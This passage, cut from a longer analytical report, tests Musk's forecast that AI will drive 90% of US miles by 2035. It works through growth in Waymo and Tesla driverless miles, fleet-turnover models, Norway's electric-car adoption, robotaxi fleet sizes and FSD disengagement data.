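| 2034 | 33% | 72% |
| November 2035 | 90% | 90% |

The S-shaped path leaves less of the growth to the final years, so more of it has to come earlier. It requires nearly three times as much driverless driving by 2030 as the constant path. Its largest gain in any one year is about 30 percentage points, which is still enormous.

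A forecast can therefore be on track while the share still looks negligible. If driverless cars in the United States are covering between 2.5 and 4.5 billion miles a year at the end of 2028, they will be on one of these paths, but people will still be driving more than 99.8% of the distance. In California, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, about 0.04% of the state's traffic if traffic stayed at its June level. The constant path reaches that share nationally in the spring of 2028.

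### How fast driverless miles are growing

Growth of 2.75 times a year works out to 29% a quarter, and the S-shaped path requires 37%. Waymo grew much more slowly than either rate in the first half of 2026. It drove 43.7 million miles in its five areas in the last quarter of 2025 and about 50 million in each of the next two quarters.

Waymo's headline total doesn't show this slowdown. A running total is the wrong thing to measure, because it would keep rising even if Waymo drove the same 50 million miles every quarter and its share of distance stayed the same. The total rose from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 271 million in June 2026, which works out at 2.75 times a year and is exactly the pace the forecast needs, but only by coincidence.

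In California, growth slowed in the first quarter, and weekly rides fell in May and June after Waymo took its cars off the freeways. It began returning them at the end of July. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than in September 2025 but only 8% above the April peak. Miles grew faster than rides and nearly doubled in a year. But even if AI's share of the distance driven in America doubled every year from 0.01%, it would be only about 5% at the end of 2035.

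Tesla is growing much faster from a much lower base. Musk said in July that its robotaxi miles were rising by more than 10% a week, according to a transcript from AllMind (2026). He was right if the December total is all driverless, since going from 380,000 to 10 million in nineteen weeks takes growth of about 19% a week. That rate can't last long, because even 10% a week would multiply the miles by 142 in a year. Kothari compares Tesla's start favourably with that of Waymo, which took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. But Waymo drove nearly all of those with a test driver at the wheel, while Tesla had collected billions of supervised miles from its customers before its robotaxi service began.

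Combining Waymo's and Tesla's mileage gives the most favourable reading of 2026. In March Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), and Tesla's driverless mileage was close to zero. The estimate of 340 million miles a year is about 6.5 million a week, which means mileage grew roughly 60% in a little over six months, an annual factor of about 2.4. That is slower than either path requires, but not hopelessly slow. Tesla supplied more than a third of the increase, and at least in California, most of the miles Waymo added were driven without passengers.

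### The broad count

Tesla's FSD drives far more miles than all robotaxis combined. Tesla's AI chief said in October 2025 that owners had passed 6 billion supervised miles, Tesla North reported, and by May 2026 the total was 10 billion. That is 4 billion miles in just under seven months, or about 7 billion a year.

The number of paying users has risen since then. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives 0.85 million active subscriptions in early 2025 and 1.28 million a year later. Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Taiwanese transcript of the second-quarter call, gives 1.5 million by July, and the number reached 1.74 million in the third quarter. If an average of about 1.2 million users drove 7 billion miles a year with the software on, each covered some 5,800 miles a year. At the same rate, 1.74 million users would cover about 10 billion miles a year. That is 0.3% of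 the distance driven in the United States, though the actual share is slightly lower because some of those users live in Canada, Europe and elsewhere.

To reach 90% from 0.3%, the broad count would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year. FSD subscriptions are growing almost that fast. They rose from 1.28 to 1.74 million in two quarters, which is equivalent to 1.85 times a year. But the size of the Tesla fleet limits this growth. In October 2025, the owners of about 12% of Teslas had paid for the software. If every Tesla in the world had used it as much as those cars did, FSD would have driven about 58 billion miles a year, less than 2% of the American total. New cars will raise that limit, and Statementdog reports that 55% of Teslas delivered in North America now come with FSD, but other carmakers' vehicles would have to drive most of the miles needed to reach 90%.

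Many new cars have Level 2 software, but hardly any manufacturer publishes how often drivers switch it on, so the total distance these systems drive is unknown. If a third of American cars had such a system and their drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, the broad count would already be close to 7%, more than twenty times the FSD figure. It would then need to grow by only a third each year to reach 90% by Musk's deadline. Chinese carmakers also sell many cars with driver assistance for city streets. If their customers drove another 10 billion miles with it, they and Tesla's users would together account for just under 0.2% of the world's distance.

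Supervised miles also matter for the narrow count. If Tesla released unsupervised FSD as a software update in mid-2027 and half of today's FSD miles became driverless, about 5 billion miles a year would move into the narrow count, fifteen times what robotaxis drive in the United States now. Older hardware or the law would hold back the other half. The driverless share would jump to around 0.15%, about a year and a half ahead of the S-shaped path. Tesla could make that jump only once, and afterwards its driverless miles would again grow only as fast as it could put more capable cars on the road and persuade their owners to let them drive.

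## Models of how fast cars on the road can be replaced

Cars last a long time, so changes in new-car sales take many years to affect most driving. If every new vehicle sold in the United States from January 2027 were driverless, AI would drive only about 64% to 74% of the distance by Musk's deadline. Reaching 90% would also require software updates that make existing cars driverless, or robotaxis that replace many of those cars.

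### How fleet turnover works

The fleet is all registered vehicles, and fleet turnover is the replacement of old vehicles by new ones. According to *Automotive Market Trends Report Q2 2025* (2025), based on registration records held by the credit-data company Experian, Americans had 295.3 million light vehicles (cars, vans and pickups) in June 2025. Over the previous twelve months, they registered 16.3 million new ones, and 12.1 million went out of use. New vehicles made up 5.5% of the fleet, within the 5% to 7% range Musk gave state governors in 2017. At that rate, it would take 18 years to sell as many vehicles as Americans now own.

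About 17% of the American fleet is more than 20 model years old, and nearly 8% is more than 25. Autobody News' *Vehicle Characteristics, ADAS Features Shifting Claims Frequency, Severity* reports that Kay Wakeman, an analyst at the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, put the average age at 12 years in May 2024.

A new vehicle technology can reach half of all miles driven several years before it reaches half of all cars, because people drive newer cars more. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) gives averages of about 15,000 miles in a vehicle's first year, 10,000 in its tenth and 5,000 in its fifteenth. It also reports, from 2012 data, that vehicles more than ten years old make up half of the fleet but cover only 20% of the distance.

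The share of distance that driverless vehicles cover in a given year is:

share = Σ q(a) × n(a) × m(a) ÷ Σ n(a) × m(a)

Here a is a vehicle's age, n(a) is the number of vehicles of that age still on the road, m(a) is the number of miles each of them covers in a year, and q(a) is the fraction of them that are driverless. Σ means adding up over all ages. The top line gives the miles covered by driverless vehicles, and the bottom line gives the miles covered by all vehicles.

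### If every new vehicle were driverless from January 2027

In this extreme case, q is 1 for every vehicle sold since January 2027 and 0 for every older one. In late November 2035, midway through the year used to judge the prediction, the oldest driverless vehicles would be just under nine years old. If sales stay at 16.3 million a year, Americans will have bought about 145 million driverless vehicles by then.

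The table is based on Litman's mileages, a constant fleet of 295 million vehicles, and the assumption that 95% of vehicles under nine years old and 80% of those between nine and fifteen are still running.

| Age in late 2035 | Vehicles | Miles a year each | Total miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 years (driverless) | 138 million | 12,800 | 1,770 billion |
| 9 to 15 years | 80 million | 7,500 | 600 billion |
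| Over 15 years | 77 million | 5,000 | 390 billion |
| All | 295 million | | 2,760 billion |

Driverless vehicles would be 47% of the fleet and cover 64% of the distance. The total is lower than the official one partly because it leaves out heavy lorries and buses.

The result depends most on how far people drive their old cars. If vehicles over ten years old still cover only 20% of the distance, as in Litman's older figure, the driverless share would be about 74%. If Americans keep scrapping as few vehicles as they did in 2025, the fleet will grow to almost 340 million, and the extra old cars will lower the share to about 59%.

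None of these is close to 90%. If vehicles more than 20 model years old each did 5,000 miles a year, they would still cover about 9% of the distance, so in this extreme case AI would reach 90% around 2046. Turnover alone would produce 90% by Musk's deadline only if every new car sold since about 2016 had been able to drive itself.

Americans could in principle replace their vehicles fast enough to meet Musk's timeline, but they would have to buy about 23 million a year from January, 40% more than now, and scrap more than 100 million older ones that still worked.

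Lorry traffic shifts to new vehicles faster than car traffic does. According to *NTP 2029-2040 Utvikling av nullutslipp og energibruk på vei* (2026), by the Norwegian road administration (Statens vegvesen), articulated lorries cover three quarters of their lifetime distance in their first five years. If American lorries are similar and every new one were driverless from 2031, software would drive most of their distance by 2036. But lorries cover far fewer miles in total than cars, so their faster turnover can't make up for the slow turnover of cars.

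### If sales rise gradually

The driverless share of new vehicle sales will not reach 100% next month. If it rises gradually, q is highest for the newest vehicles and falls with age. In each row of the table below, the lower figure uses the fleet in the previous table, and the higher one uses Litman's 20% for vehicles over ten years old.

| Driverless share of new vehicles | Share of distance, year to May 2036 |
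|---|---|
| 100% from January 2027 | 64% to 74% |
| Rises steadily from zero in January 2027 to 100% in November 2035 | 34% to 39% |
| Rises steadily from zero in January 2030 to 50% in November 2035 | 12% to 14% |

Even the middle row is very optimistic. Driverless vehicles' share of new sales would have to rise by 11 percentage points every year, starting immediately, and households still can't buy one. The start date matters a great deal because a vehicle sold in 2034 has little time to replace an older one.

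The broad count includes miles driven under human supervision. Many cars on the road already have driver assistance, so more cars could be equipped within ten years than if only driverless cars counted. But to reach 90%, drivers would have to switch the software on for nearly every mile, and replacing older cars does not affect whether they do.

### Norway's electric cars

New-car sales in Norway have already shifted almost entirely to electric cars, a change nearly as large as the shift to self-driving cars in these cases. Norway is a good test of turnover because Norwegians replace their cars at nearly the American rate. They have bought about 153,000 new cars a year over the past fifteen years, or 5.3% of the 2.9 million they own.

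The sales and fleet figures below come from Norway's road traffic information council, as presented by its director, Stokke (2026), in *Bilåret 2025*. The kilometre column is an estimate that assumes electric cars cover a fifth more distance than the average Norwegian car, which covered 11,215 km in 2024 according to Statistics Norway's *Road traffic volumes* (2025).

| Year | Electric share of new cars | Electric share of cars on the road | Electric share of car kilometres (estimate) |
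|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42.4% | 10% | 11% |
| 2020 | 54.3% | 12% | 15% |
| 2021 | 64.5% | 16% | 19% |
| 2022 | 79.3% | 21% | 25% |
| 2023 | 82.4% | 24% | 29% |
| 2024 | 88.9% | 27% | 33% |
| 2025 | 95.9% | 33% | 39% |

The estimate could be off by several percentage points. CleanTechnica's *End Of The Oil Age Preview* (2023) found that the average electric car in Norway covers a good deal more distance than the average diesel car, and far more than the average petrol car, mainly because it is newer. But even if electric cars drove 1.5 times as far as the average car, they would account for just under 50% of kilometres in 2025. In 2017, electric vehicles covered 4% of the distance driven by all Norwegian road vehicles, according to Statistics Norway's *Strong growth in driving with electric cars and hybrids*.

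Six years after electric cars passed half of new sales in Norway, they were still only a third of the cars on the road. Moja Norwegia's *Norway's Diesel and Gasoline Market Collapses. Spectacular Record Set Among the Fjords* (2026) reported that by April 2026 they had reached 98.6% of new sales and a little over a third of the fleet. Because almost all new cars are now electric, the fleet share depends on how quickly Norwegians get rid of their petrol and diesel cars. The electric share of the fleet has recently grown by four to five percentage points a year, and at that pace it will reach 90% between 2037 and 2040.

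Forecasters have overestimated this pace before. In late 2023 CleanTechnica expected about 6% of the fleet to switch each year, which it called conservative, and so predicted that fully electric cars and plug-in hybrids would together make up half of the fleet by the end of 2026. Fully electric cars have since gained about four percentage points a year, and CleanTechnica expected plug-in hybrids to peak at 8% of the fleet. Even if plug-in hybrids had reached that peak, the two together would have made up about 40% of the fleet at the end of 2025, so they are very unlikely to reach half by the end of 2026.

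The Norwegian figures also support one assumption in the American calculation, because they suggest that hardly any of the newer cars have been scrapped. Norwegians bought about 720,000 new electric cars from 2020 to 2025, and the number on the road rose by 685,000, or 95% of that total. The comparison isn't exact, because some second-hand cars were imported or exported.

Denmark is a few years behind Norway. Electric cars made up 68.2% of new Danish cars in 2025, up from 51.4% in 2024, but only 19% of cars on the road (541,000 of 2.91 million), according to Statistics Denmark's *7 ud af 10 nye biler kører på el i 2025* (2026). People easily confuse sales with use. The Driven (2022), an Australian site about electric cars, reported that guesses at the share of distance driven by electric cars in Norway were far from the real figure.

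If driverless cars in the United States followed the path of electric cars in Norway, ending in 2035, they would have to make up 42% of new sales and a tenth of the fleet by 2029. They would then cover about 39% of the distance at Musk's deadline, close to the middle row of the table of gradual cases. Norway gave buyers of electric cars large tax breaks for many years, and the cars were legal on every road.

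The comparison with electric cars is too hard on Musk's prediction in two ways. A software update could make some existing cars self-driving, but it can't make a petrol car electric. A busy robotaxi could also replace several cars, while an electric car replaces roughly one.

### How long safety features took to spread

Insurers have studied the same delay for safety equipment. Side airbags were available in a quarter of registered American vehicles after 10 years and in half after 15, and the Highway Loss Data Institute expected them to reach 95% after 31, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, took 16 years to reach a quarter.

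Systems that warn of a crash ahead or brake for it are closer to self-driving, since they also have to interpret the road. They came to the United States in 2000, and HLDI (2015) projected that they would not be in 95% of vehicles until 2045. The institute calculated that a government requirement to put them on every 2016 model would bring that date forward by at most six years, since it would not apply to cars already on the road.

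Part of the delay comes from carmakers, who usually put a new feature in a few luxury models first. Even once every new car has the feature, older cars without it take years to replace. The United States has required rear cameras on all new light vehicles since May 2018, and HLDI estimated that 71% of vehicles would have one in 2026. That is well above the 47% in the extreme driverless case, because many cars had cameras before the rule. Automotive Fleet reported that HLDI did not expect rear cameras to reach 95% of vehicles until 2039, 21 years after the rule took effect.

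These figures are shares of vehicles, so the shares of distance would be higher in the early years. They are mostly projections from past trends. But like the evidence from Norway, they indicate that replacing nearly a whole fleet takes about two decades after all new cars have the new equipment.

### Software updates to cars already sold

A software update can make a car driverless only if the car already has good enough cameras, computers, brakes and steering. Tesla is the only large carmaker that has promised such an update to ordinary owners.

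Tesla has sold about ten million cars worldwide. If all of them were still running, received the update and drove themselves 12,000 miles a year, they would cover 120 billion miles. That is 1% of the distance driven worldwide, or 3.6% of the American total if all those cars were in the United States. The real number would be lower, since cars with Hardware 3 or older computers couldn't receive the update.

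If Tesla sold 3 million cars a year from 2027, almost twice as many as in 2025, there would be about 37 million capable Teslas by late 2035, counting all the old ones. They would cover about 440 billion miles a year. Even if all of them were in America, that would be only about 13% of the distance driven there.

Other carmakers would have to update their cars too, and most of their cars on the road today have too little equipment. HLDI estimated that 43% of American vehicles would have automatic emergency braking in 2026, up from 18% in 2021. Many of these vehicles have only a forward-facing camera or radar, so they can't detect what is beside or behind them well enough to drive themselves. If an update could somehow enable all 127 million vehicles with automatic braking to drive themselves, they would cover about 1.6 trillion miles a year, roughly half of the national total.

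Updates also help by letting carmakers install the hardware before the software is ready. If every new car from January 2027 had the right sensors and computer, the software could arrive as late as 2034 and AI could still reach the 64% to 74% of the extreme case. So the important date for this route is the year when nearly all carmakers start fitting hardware that turns out to be good enough. They have to choose that hardware before anyone knows what the finished software will need, and Tesla has already guessed wrong with Hardware 3.

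### Fifty million robotaxis

Robotaxis could take over driving faster than cars are replaced, because each one drives more than a private car. A private car is parked for most of the day, while a Waymo in California covers up to about 63,000 miles a year. At 60,000 miles a year each, about 50 million robotaxis could drive 2,991 billion miles, which is 90% of the Federal Highway Administration's total mileage for 2025. That is a sixth of the current number of light vehicles, but about 10,000 times the number of robotaxis Waymo and Tesla have now.

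Fifty million is a low estimate, because it assumes that total traffic stays the same. If traffic grows at its current pace until 2036, the number rises to 55 million. Empty miles matter more. People would still want to make their journeys, and the empty driving would come on top:

| Empty share of robotaxi miles | Robotaxis needed for 90% of distance |
|---|---|
| None | 50 million |
| One third | 71 million |
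| 47.9%, as at Waymo in California last summer | 88 million |

Rush hour is another difficulty, mainly because most commuters travel in the same direction. If a tenth of the day's driving fell in the busiest hour, each of 50 million robotaxis would have to cover about 16 miles in that hour, which is possible in most traffic. But after dropping someone in the city centre, many cars would have to return to the suburbs empty to fetch the next person, so a fleet that serves commuters would probably drive more empty miles.

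Factories could build this many cars. A robotaxi that covers 60,000 miles a year might last five years, or 300,000 miles, so carmakers would have to build nearly all of the robotaxis in service in late 2035 during the previous five years, at about 10 million a year. Americans buy 16.3 million new vehicles a year, and the world's factories make roughly 90 million. American robotaxis would therefore take about a ninth of world production, and they would replace many ordinary sales. To cover 90% of the world's distance, carmakers would have to make about 36 million robotaxis a year, or two fifths of current production.

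Current plans are much smaller. Musk said in October 2024 that Tesla was aiming for at least two million Cybercabs a year, and production has only just begun. Waymo said in 2025 that the factory it runs with the car-parts maker Magna in Mesa, Arizona, could eventually build tens of thousands of robotaxis a year. If Tesla reached two million a year by the end of 2030 and held that rate, it would have ten million Cybercabs in service in late 2035. They would cover 600 billion miles a year, or 18% of the distance driven in America, and robotaxis from the Mesa factory would add less than one percentage point.

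A robotaxi's annual mileage has the largest effect on these numbers. If each one drove 30,000 miles a year, covering 90% of distance would take 100 million cars. Each car would last longer, so factories would not have to make twice as many each year to maintain the fleet. But building up a fleet that large by 2036 would be much harder.

### Combining the routes

Combining these routes gives AI a larger share of distance than any of them alone. In one combination, driverless cars rise steadily to 100% of sales by November 2035, and ten million Cybercabs are added. AI then drives 46% to 50% of American distance if the robotaxis draw passengers equally from driverless and human-driven private cars. If they replace only miles that people would have driven themselves, the share is 52% to 57%. The sales growth and the number of Cybercabs are both optimistic, yet people would still drive about half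 of the miles.

Near 90%, it matters even more whose miles the robotaxis replace. Even if every new private vehicle were driverless from January, reaching 90% would still require robotaxis to replace miles driven in older cars. That would take about 9 to 14 million robotaxis if they replaced only those miles, or 34 to 40 million if they also took passengers from the new cars. A cheap robotaxi service that persuaded people to give up their fifteen-year-old cars would therefore raise AI's share of distance far more than one that wealthy people used instead of their new Teslas.

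### Published adoption models

Litman, of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has published forecasts for each decade and updated them in April 2026. He assumes that Level 5 vehicles go on sale in the late 2020s, cost much more than ordinary cars at first and work poorly in some conditions. In his forecasts, their price then falls each decade.

| Decade | Share of new sales | Share of fleet | Share of travel |
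|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 2% to 5% | 1% to 2% | 1% to 4% |
| 2040s | 20% to 40% | 10% to 20% | 10% to 30% |
| 2050s | 40% to 60% | 20% to 40% | 30% to 50% |
| 2060s | 80% to 100% | 40% to 60% | 50% to 80% |

In Litman's forecast, AI would drive at most 4% of distance by Musk's deadline and would not reach 90% before the 2070s, if ever. These figures are low much more because he expects self-driving cars to sell slowly than because old cars are replaced slowly. He bases his sales estimates on earlier car technologies, such as automatic transmissions, which took about 50 years to spread, and navigation systems, which took more than 30. He argues that people seldom buy a new car just to get a new feature.

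That is true of navigation systems, but less clearly of a car that lets its owner sleep or work on the way. The history he relies on is also out of date on electric cars, an important case. His 2026 edition still puts them at about 1% of vehicle sales, although they make up more than two thirds of sales in Denmark and nearly all in Norway. Car buyers can switch quickly when the new product is good and the government makes it cheap.

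By his own figures, Litman is also too pessimistic about how fast cars can be replaced. He writes that for most travel to be autonomous by 2045, nearly all vehicles made after 2035 would have to drive themselves and people would have to buy new cars much faster than usual. But if vehicles up to ten years old cover 80% of the distance, ten years of ordinary sales would be more than enough. His doubts about robotaxis are better founded. He thinks they will be inconvenient and inefficient outside dense cities, and most Americans live in suburbs and rural areas.

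Prateek Bansal and Kara Kockelman (2017), in *Forecasting Americans' Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, asked 2,167 Americans what they would pay for various kinds of automation, then simulated year by year which households would sell, buy or keep a car. If the price of Level 4 automation fell by 5% a year and people's willingness to pay stayed the same, 24.8% of privately owned light vehicles would have it by 2045. If the price fell by 10% a year and willingness to pay rose by 10% a year, the share would be 87.2%.

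The simulated households buy and scrap cars in much the same way in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from prices and what people will pay. Both are hard to predict from a survey about a product that hardly anyone had tried in 2015, when the simulation starts. The model also leaves out heavily used robotaxis, which could raise the share of distance sooner. But even its most favourable case takes thirty years to reach 87% of private vehicles, in 2045, nine years after Musk's date.

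## Tests of where self-driving systems can drive

Self-driving software can now attempt most American roads, but on most of them it needs a driver watching. In the United States, cars with nobody inside responsible for the driving operate only in parts of certain cities, nearly all of which have mild winters. Waymo's driverless cars have not carried passengers on freeways since mid-November 2026. To reach 90% of distance by the narrow count, driverless cars would have to work on nearly all the roads where supervised ones do.

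### How a car drives itself

Many times a second, a self-driving car senses its surroundings, predicts how everything nearby will move, chooses a path and works the controls.

Suppose a self-driving car is doing 30 mph on a city street. The software uses sensor data to work out that a cyclist is 40 metres ahead, a van is parked 15 metres beyond her, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. It predicts that she will swing out around the van in about three seconds, but it also has to allow for less likely events, such as the van's door opening. It then compares possible paths, such as overtaking her now or braking and following her past the van, on collision risk, traffic rules, comfort and lost time. Finally, it turns the chosen path into steering and braking. By then the car has moved and the cyclist may have done something else, so the software repeats the process.

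A car can fail at any of these steps, and better sensors only help with the first.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar, lidar and maps

Tesla feeds camera images into one large neural network, which directly produces steering and speed commands. The network learned mainly from recordings of people driving. Tesla moved city driving to this design during 2024 and motorway driving at the end of September, replacing rules written by programmers, according to Fortune (2025). A camera doesn't measure distance, so the network has to infer it from how large things look and how they shift as the car moves.

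Lidar measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back, which is 0.67 millionths of a second for a wall 100 metres away. Radar measures speed as well as distance and works better in fog. The sensor set that Waymo (2024) designed for its newest cars has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and several microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres in all directions. Waymo also makes a detailed map of the streets before it opens a service. The car finds its exact position by comparing its lidar measurements with the map, which also shows where a stop line is when a lorry hides it. Waymo uses neural networks too, so the designs differ mainly in their sensors and maps.

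Tesla has the advantage on cost, especially for private cars. If the extra sensors cost $10,000, they would add about 3 cents a mile to a robotaxi that lasts 300,000 miles. For a household that drives 12,000 miles a year for 15 years, they would add nearly 6 cents a mile, and the household would pay the full $10,000 up front. Waymo has been narrowing the cost gap by using fewer sensors. Electrek reported that its previous cars had 29 cameras and five lidars, and that the new set has 42% fewer sensors in total.

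Waymo argues that safe AI needs "equally resilient inputs", in a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026). If low sun blinds a camera, the lidar and radar still work. Tesla's side usually replies that sensors can disagree, and the software then has to choose which to use. The companies' records can't show which approach is more reliable, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their maps, training and choice of streets.

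Tesla's best argument is that its system can expand to new places more easily than Waymo's. Musk says the technology "works anywhere" and has criticised Waymo's mapping and long testing, according to Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026). In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, the blogger Roth argues that because Tesla trains on roads of every kind, when its software becomes reliable enough, that will happen nearly everywhere at once, while Waymo has to prepare each city.

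So far, though, Tesla has also launched its robotaxis city by city, in small areas. Tesla started with two vehicles in Houston, where Waymo's limited service covered 23 square miles, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). Roth projects that self-driving systems will be reliable enough for driverless use in Texas in 2030 or 2031, but in Oregon and California only between 2033 and 2035.

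### Freeways and winter weather

Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, so supervised software drives better on them than in cities. In early 2025, FSD averaged 40 miles between safety-critical interventions in city driving, less than its average across all driving, according to Fortune. Yet driverless cars came to city streets first. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop on a street where traffic moves at 25 mph, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

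Before the current pause, Waymo used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas in all. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around police cars deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

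Similar incidents had led to the freeway pause in May, and Waymo's corrections did not prevent more of them. The cars probably detected the cones and barriers, since lidar is good at that, but they seem to have failed to recognize that the road was closed. A detailed map helps little with this because it shows the road as it was before the workers arrived.

Driverless cars have barely been tested in snow at scale, because few of the cities where they operate get much of it. Waymo (2026) says its newest system will let it expand into places with "extreme winter weather", but that remains a design goal until the cars have driven there for a few winters.

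### Reporters' rides in Texas

Reuters reporters tried Tesla's robotaxis in Dallas, Houston and Austin in spring 2026. In Dallas, one reporter needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip that usually takes 20 minutes. He searched for 36 minutes before the app offered a car, which was 19 minutes away. The car avoided the expressway, drove for almost 35 minutes on ordinary streets and dropped him a 15-minute walk from City Hall. A support agent told him the area was "restricted", although it was on Tesla's published service map.

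On another ride the car failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway exit, and went around the block each time. It made the turn soon after he described the problem to a remote attendant. In Houston a second reporter got one ride, but the app cancelled her next one and she found no other car in half an hour.

In the more systematic Austin test, a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time, and no car was available in 27% of checks.

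Long waits are mostly evidence of too few cars. Tesla had about 50 in Austin, compared with more than 250 Waymos, and has since added many more across its cities. The distant drop-offs and the missed turn are better evidence about the driving, because they show that Tesla kept the cars away from streets well inside its own map and that the cars could fail at an unusual junction. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* links the small fleet to the driving, since Musk had told investors that checking the software's safety limited expansion. On that reading, Tesla had few cars because it didn't yet trust them to drive safely.

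A handful of rides can reveal a weakness but is too small a sample to show how common it is. Later complaints are also anecdotal. Electrek reported that in August a Dallas customer filmed a robotaxi stuck in the middle of the road and gave up on the service.

### Miles between interventions

Tesla doesn't publish how often drivers have to take over from FSD. The longest public record of FSD's ability is the FSD Community Tracker, which collects reports from volunteer owners who use the car's screen to log problems as they drive. A disengagement is when the driver takes over, and a critical disengagement is when they do so for safety, for example because the car was about to run a red light. The tracker counts small corrections, such as a tap on the accelerator, separately.

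Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, reported about 340 miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2.9 in July 2025. Roth later extracted the tracker's data and got these averages, which combine city and motorway driving:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

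That is a fifteenfold improvement over about four years, and most of it came with version 14. But a car driven 12,000 miles a year would still need its driver to prevent something dangerous about six times a year.

Roth compares this with the roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements that he says Waymo had reached when it removed its safety drivers. He converts that to 48,000 miles of mixed driving, about 25 times FSD's level in June. If FSD keeps doubling its mileage roughly once a year, as it has recently, it would reach that level around 2031. He gives a range of 2030 to 2033, which looks too narrow. His curve has only six points, and the most heavily weighted one is an average across all of version 14, while the others each cover a single release. He also says the uncertainty in the projected mileage grows to a factor of about 100 by 2032.

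The data have other weaknesses. Roth found 387 testers, compared with more than a million FSD subscribers, and the testers are more enthusiastic and experienced than most owners. They also choose when to switch the software on. Critical disengagements are now so rare that a few can greatly change the average. If testers drive 8,000 miles and record four critical disengagements, the estimate is 2,000 miles per disengagement, but the true figure could plausibly be from 800 to 7,300.

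Roth shows that a few unusually clean drives by early-access users produced version 14.1's apparent peak of 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements in late 2025. The figure fell sharply when Tesla released 14.2 widely, and some people concluded that the software had got worse, but Roth shows that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed. Only 17 testers had usable figures for both versions 13 and 14, and 12 of them did as well or better with 14.

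Intervention counts are useful for tracking progress between versions, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen without a driver. A cautious driver takes over before it is clear whether the car would have handled the situation, so some critical disengagements would have ended harmlessly. Roth estimates one major crash for every 2,700 critical disengagements, but those crashes happened despite a watching driver, and nobody knows how many of the 2,700 would have become crashes without one.

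### Version 15 and the older computers

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to early-access customers on 21 November 2026 and plans a wide release in December. According to Le Fil IA's *Tesla lance son spectaculaire FSD v15* (2026), Musk says the new version's neural network has about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from about 1 billion, so that it can learn a larger number of rare situations. Tesla says critical interventions are 25 times rarer than before, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company hasn't given the earlier rate or the conditions under which it measured either rate.

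If the comparison is with the tracker's 1,950 miles, version 15 would average about 49,000 miles between critical interventions. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites a similar Electrek estimate of 50,000 miles. At that rate, FSD would have reached Roth's threshold about four years early, which would be very important for Musk's forecast.

It is too soon to believe this claim. The first users are a small, enthusiastic group, as they were with version 14.1. The commentator Sawyer Merritt found version 15 more careful around pedestrians on a drive of about 25 minutes, but version 14 would also have completed most such drives without trouble. To show with 95% confidence that the software averages at least 48,000 miles between critical interventions, testers would have to drive about 144,000 miles without one. Tesla's customers drive roughly 27 million supervised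 miles a day, so the company could settle the question within days of a wide release by publishing its own counts of critical interventions.

Musk says Tesla's robotaxis also run version 15 of FSD, but the release notes don't mention autonomous driving and owners still have to supervise the system (Schock, 2026, *FSD 15 ist da*).

Version 15 also needs a recent computer:

| Computer | Cars | Driverless use |
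|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | About 4 million, built from 2019 to early 2023 | Musk says it can't do it |
| AI4 (Hardware 4) | Built since 2023 | Tesla says it is good enough, but owners don't have it yet |
| AI4.5 | Some newer cars | As for AI4 |
| AI4 Plus | Due in 2027 | Not yet in cars |
| AI5 | Volume production hoped for late in 2027 | Goes first into Tesla's humanoid robots |

Hardware 3 has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of AI4, according to Quartz (2026). Bandwidth is how fast the processor can read the network's parameters, and it limits how often a large network can make a decision. Reading 10 billion one-byte parameters 20 times a second, once per decision, would require 200 gigabytes a second. With an eighth of that, the car could make only 2.5 decisions a second, and at 60 mph it would travel 11 metres between them instead of 1.3. Tesla has therefore given Hardware 3 cars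 a smaller network, version 14 Lite.

About two fifths of all the cars Tesla has sold have Hardware 3. Musk said in April that these cars would need new cameras as well as new computers. In July he called an upgrade sensible "at some point" but gave no date or cost, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). AI4 could turn out to be inadequate too. Electrek (2026) observed that Tesla has shipped or announced three versions of it in about two years, even though the computer is supposed to be finished.

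### What remote assistance does

Waymo's cars had 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about 1,760 a day, or four for every 100 rides. The cars averaged 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or one every 200 miles or so.

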